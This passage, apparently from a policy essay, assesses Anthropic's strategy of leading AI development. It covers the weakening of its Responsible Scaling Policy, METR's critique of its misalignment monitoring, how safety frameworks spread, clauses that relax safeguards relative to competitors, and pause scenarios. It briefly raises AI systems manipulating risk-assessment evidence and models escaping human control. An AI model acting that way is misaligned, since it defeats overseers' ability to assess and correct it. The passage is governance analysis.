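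OpenAI withheld a finished model two months before Anthropic announced its training delay, although supporters of Anthropic's lead often treat OpenAI as the less careful rival. A laboratory that justifies racing by its distrust of OpenAI should therefore probably lower its k somewhat.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability and the protections that each would require. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

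Williams and Freund analyze the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group in London. Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

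The old promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Employees do not seem to have stressed this exception. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic staff saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz sums up the new position as freedom to release potentially unsafe models if someone else does it first.

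Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value its additions, such as a report every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. But they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and that if the problem is collective, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

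Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes some conditional promises for "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
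| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises don't require a delay if Anthropic and a careless competitor reach this level at about the same time, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and not every competitor is safe. This is a large gap, and it covers the situation that worries people most about a close race. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in situations that these promises don't cover, and its six-week delay is evidence that it meant this. It slowed down alone nine months after saying that it could not commit to doing so. But rivals and regulators can't plan around a pause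 while Anthropic remains free to decide against it.

### Whether the company would know when to slow down

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that its models were unlikely to be able to do serious harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. On October 20, the independent evaluator METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training.

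METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is a serious problem for the case for leading. As a company at the frontier advances, it removes the protection that limited capability provides, and if it fails to notice the risk rising, it will not know when to slow down. The delays so far came when METR thought the risk was low, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a pause were urgent and might mean losing the lead for good. In Anthropic's favor, it let outsiders see evidence it had withheld from the public and publish a critical verdict. If rivals copied that practice, everyone would know more about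 the risk.

### Which safety practices spread, and why

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice that began at Anthropic and spread. OpenAI published one in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic's example.

Governments helped safety frameworks spread. Before a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month. Anthropic gave other companies a model to follow, but its example might have spread much more slowly without the deadline. Legislators then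 used the frameworks as a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the European Union's AI Act. These laws may be Anthropic's most lasting influence, since a company can't drop a legal duty as easily as a voluntary one.

Outside testing has a more mixed origin. OpenAI and Anthropic both let the group that later became METR test their models in early 2023, so neither clearly copied the other. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Amodei reports that the evaluators have started work, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. But METR had published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, before Amodei made his proposal. The attack probably did at least as much as Anthropic's example to persuade people that companies needed outside scrutiny.

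The calls to slow down followed a similar course. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on September 6 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei published his first essay on pacing six days later. By September 14 the leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies had joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Such statements spread within days because companies give up little by making them. Two weeks later OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but the model had failed OpenAI's own tests, which is enough to explain the decision without any influence from Anthropic.

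OpenAI was also first to publish its training losses, which Zarkesh regards as a possible basis for a pacing agreement. By publishing its own, Anthropic could show that it will copy a rival as readily as it hopes rivals will copy it. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards may not apply here, because disclosing a figure does not itself reduce any risk.

Governments took the lead again with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

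| Practice | Who moved first | Likely reasons it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic | Imitation, then government deadlines and laws |
| Outside testing | OpenAI and Anthropic | Shared concern, later incidents |
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic | Incidents and government encouragement |
| Calls for a slowdown | OpenAI and Anthropic | Incidents and public alarm |
| Published training losses | OpenAI | Too early to tell |
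| Shared incident alerts | Governments and companies together | Diplomacy |

Amodei's best evidence of pure imitation is still his account of recruiting, in which other companies adopt a practice after candidates cite it as a reason for choosing Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes this effect but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about. Recruiting pressure also favors practices visible from outside, and many of the most important protections, such as internal monitoring, are hard to see.

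Companies that adopt a practice voluntarily may still oppose a law that requires it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Anthropic's record is uneven too. It supported SB 53, but its draft federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, would have overridden significant parts of state law. After strong criticism, Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The criticism may have changed his mind, which would mean that public pressure influenced the leading company as well as those following it.

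### Safeguards that depend on a competitor's

Rivals can also copy each other's exceptions to safety commitments. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of 13 organizations and found that at least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Such a provision could let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones.

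Anthropic's first policy allowed it to relax its safety requirements only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 the company broadened the exception to cover cases where any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon adopted related language in February 2025, and OpenAI did so that April. The companies may have reached the idea separately, but it spread at least as fast as the safety frameworks.

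If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, a second company's safeguards may prevent very little, and they slow that company down and lose it customers. OpenAI set four conditions for relaxing its own safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that the competitor's model is as described, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor.

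Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgments reliably. A company would have to know what the competitor's model can do. In May 2025 Anthropic could not determine whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. A company would also have to know how good the competitor's safeguards are, and competitors keep many of them secret. Mistakes can save a company money if it overrates the competitor's model or underrates its safeguards.

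Even with perfect information, the total risk would stay the same only under special conditions. The risk of deliberate misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the unprotected model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two models together. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of users, so a second careless product adds to the harm. If two models each have a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 percent.

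Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could erode. One careless company could set off a sudden drop as others relax their safeguards to keep up, or each company could make a change that seems negligible on its own. If six companies in turn each accept a 10 percent increase in the industry's total risk, that risk rises by 77 percent. Williams and colleagues add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

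OpenAI's fourth condition offers some protection against companies repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. Two companies that each promise to stay more protective than the other cannot undercut each other. But both could lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that made no such promise. The least careful developer with a comparable model would then largely determine how careful the others are, whereas Amodei hopes a leader can make the others more careful.

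These clauses rest on the same reasoning as a company's decision to build a dangerous model because someone else soon will. The new Anthropic policy makes this reasoning more visible by listing the strongest protections as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But OpenAI, at least, reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

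### What a company could do with a month

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct a plan that resembles Alexander's plan C. The company would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It would then complete the rapid self-improvement of AI and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from other projects. CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month.

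Public releases make that estimate plausible, since GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within eight days. Amodei's remark that companies are a few months apart suggests a longer lead, but he was describing all the American frontier companies, and the top two can be much closer. Nobody outside the companies knows how far apart their unreleased models are.

CA23 criticizes Anthropic but calls its models obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, considers commercial success extremely useful for influencing policy, and accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. That last judgment is more persuasive from a critic than from Anthropic itself. It also means that Anthropic's lead could do some good by leading rivals to copy its safety practices, even if the lead is too short for the final pause.

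A month is long enough for a 14-day wait but not for the six-week training delay. One of the safety goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* took seven and a half months. On February 19, 2026, the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program. It finished on October 6, almost three months early. The problem was well defined, and Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind.

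Harder problems, mainly aligning superintelligent AI, could take far longer. Lifland expects alignment to take many years even with AI's help. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether it needs 10 to 30 years of research that people cannot speed up by working in parallel, and whether Anthropic is prepared for a pause of ten years or more.

| Task | Time | Fits in a month? |
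|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capability research | 14 days | Yes |
| Anthropic's delay for security and alignment work | At least 6 weeks | No |
| Building Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks | 7.5 months | No |
| Aligning superintelligence with high confidence, in Lifland's view | Many years | No |

AI could speed up the research. If AI systems did everything ten times faster, they could do ten months of present work in a month, enough for the jailbreak project. But some steps depend on people. Anthropic compared its automated system with bug bounties that ran for nearly five months, from April 20 to September 11, and faster software would not have made the human participants search faster. Another problem is that AI systems might be able to manipulate the evidence once they do much of the research behind a risk assessment, as Anthropic warns in its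 policy. A company that paused because it distrusted its best model would be relying on that model, or a weaker one, to find out what was wrong.

### A short pause as an alarm

The best reply to CA23 is that a pause could be worth more as a warning than as research time. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a scenario in which Anthropic has a two-month lead when its safety researchers find that two of their main reasons for trusting a model have failed. The company's policy then requires it to delay, and it loses perhaps $2 billion of market value a day, or $60 billion in a month. Governments and competitors might dismiss another essay about the dangers of AI, but they would find it hard to believe that a company had given up so much money for publicity.

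An alarm could also lengthen the lead. If the two leading companies paused together in response, the time they had would depend on how far behind the next developer was. The best open-weight model trailed by about three months in early December 2026, so a joint pause could give both companies considerably more time than either would have alone. They could use that time to negotiate a longer pause.

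The scenario assumes a lead of two months. With a lead of less than a month, Anthropic might conclude that it had no significant lead and that its policy did not require a pause. The scenario also assumes that the company will try the easiest remedies before it stops training, and these might hide the problem without solving it. A government might also refuse to act on a warning. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the country could not pause because China would not.

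OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a small alarm of this kind, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 six weeks later. The release is only weak evidence against the reply, because OpenAI had stopped one product and was still developing others. A company that halted all its frontier training and let outside evaluators confirm the reason would send a much stronger signal.

Supporters of leading can also answer that most safety work doesn't have to wait for a pause. Anthropic built its jailbreak-finding system while training and selling models. If such tools are ready in advance, a company could spend its last month running them on the new model and fixing faults it already understands. But the month would be far too short if the tests revealed a kind of misalignment that no earlier model had shown, and the company would then need its competitors to wait too.
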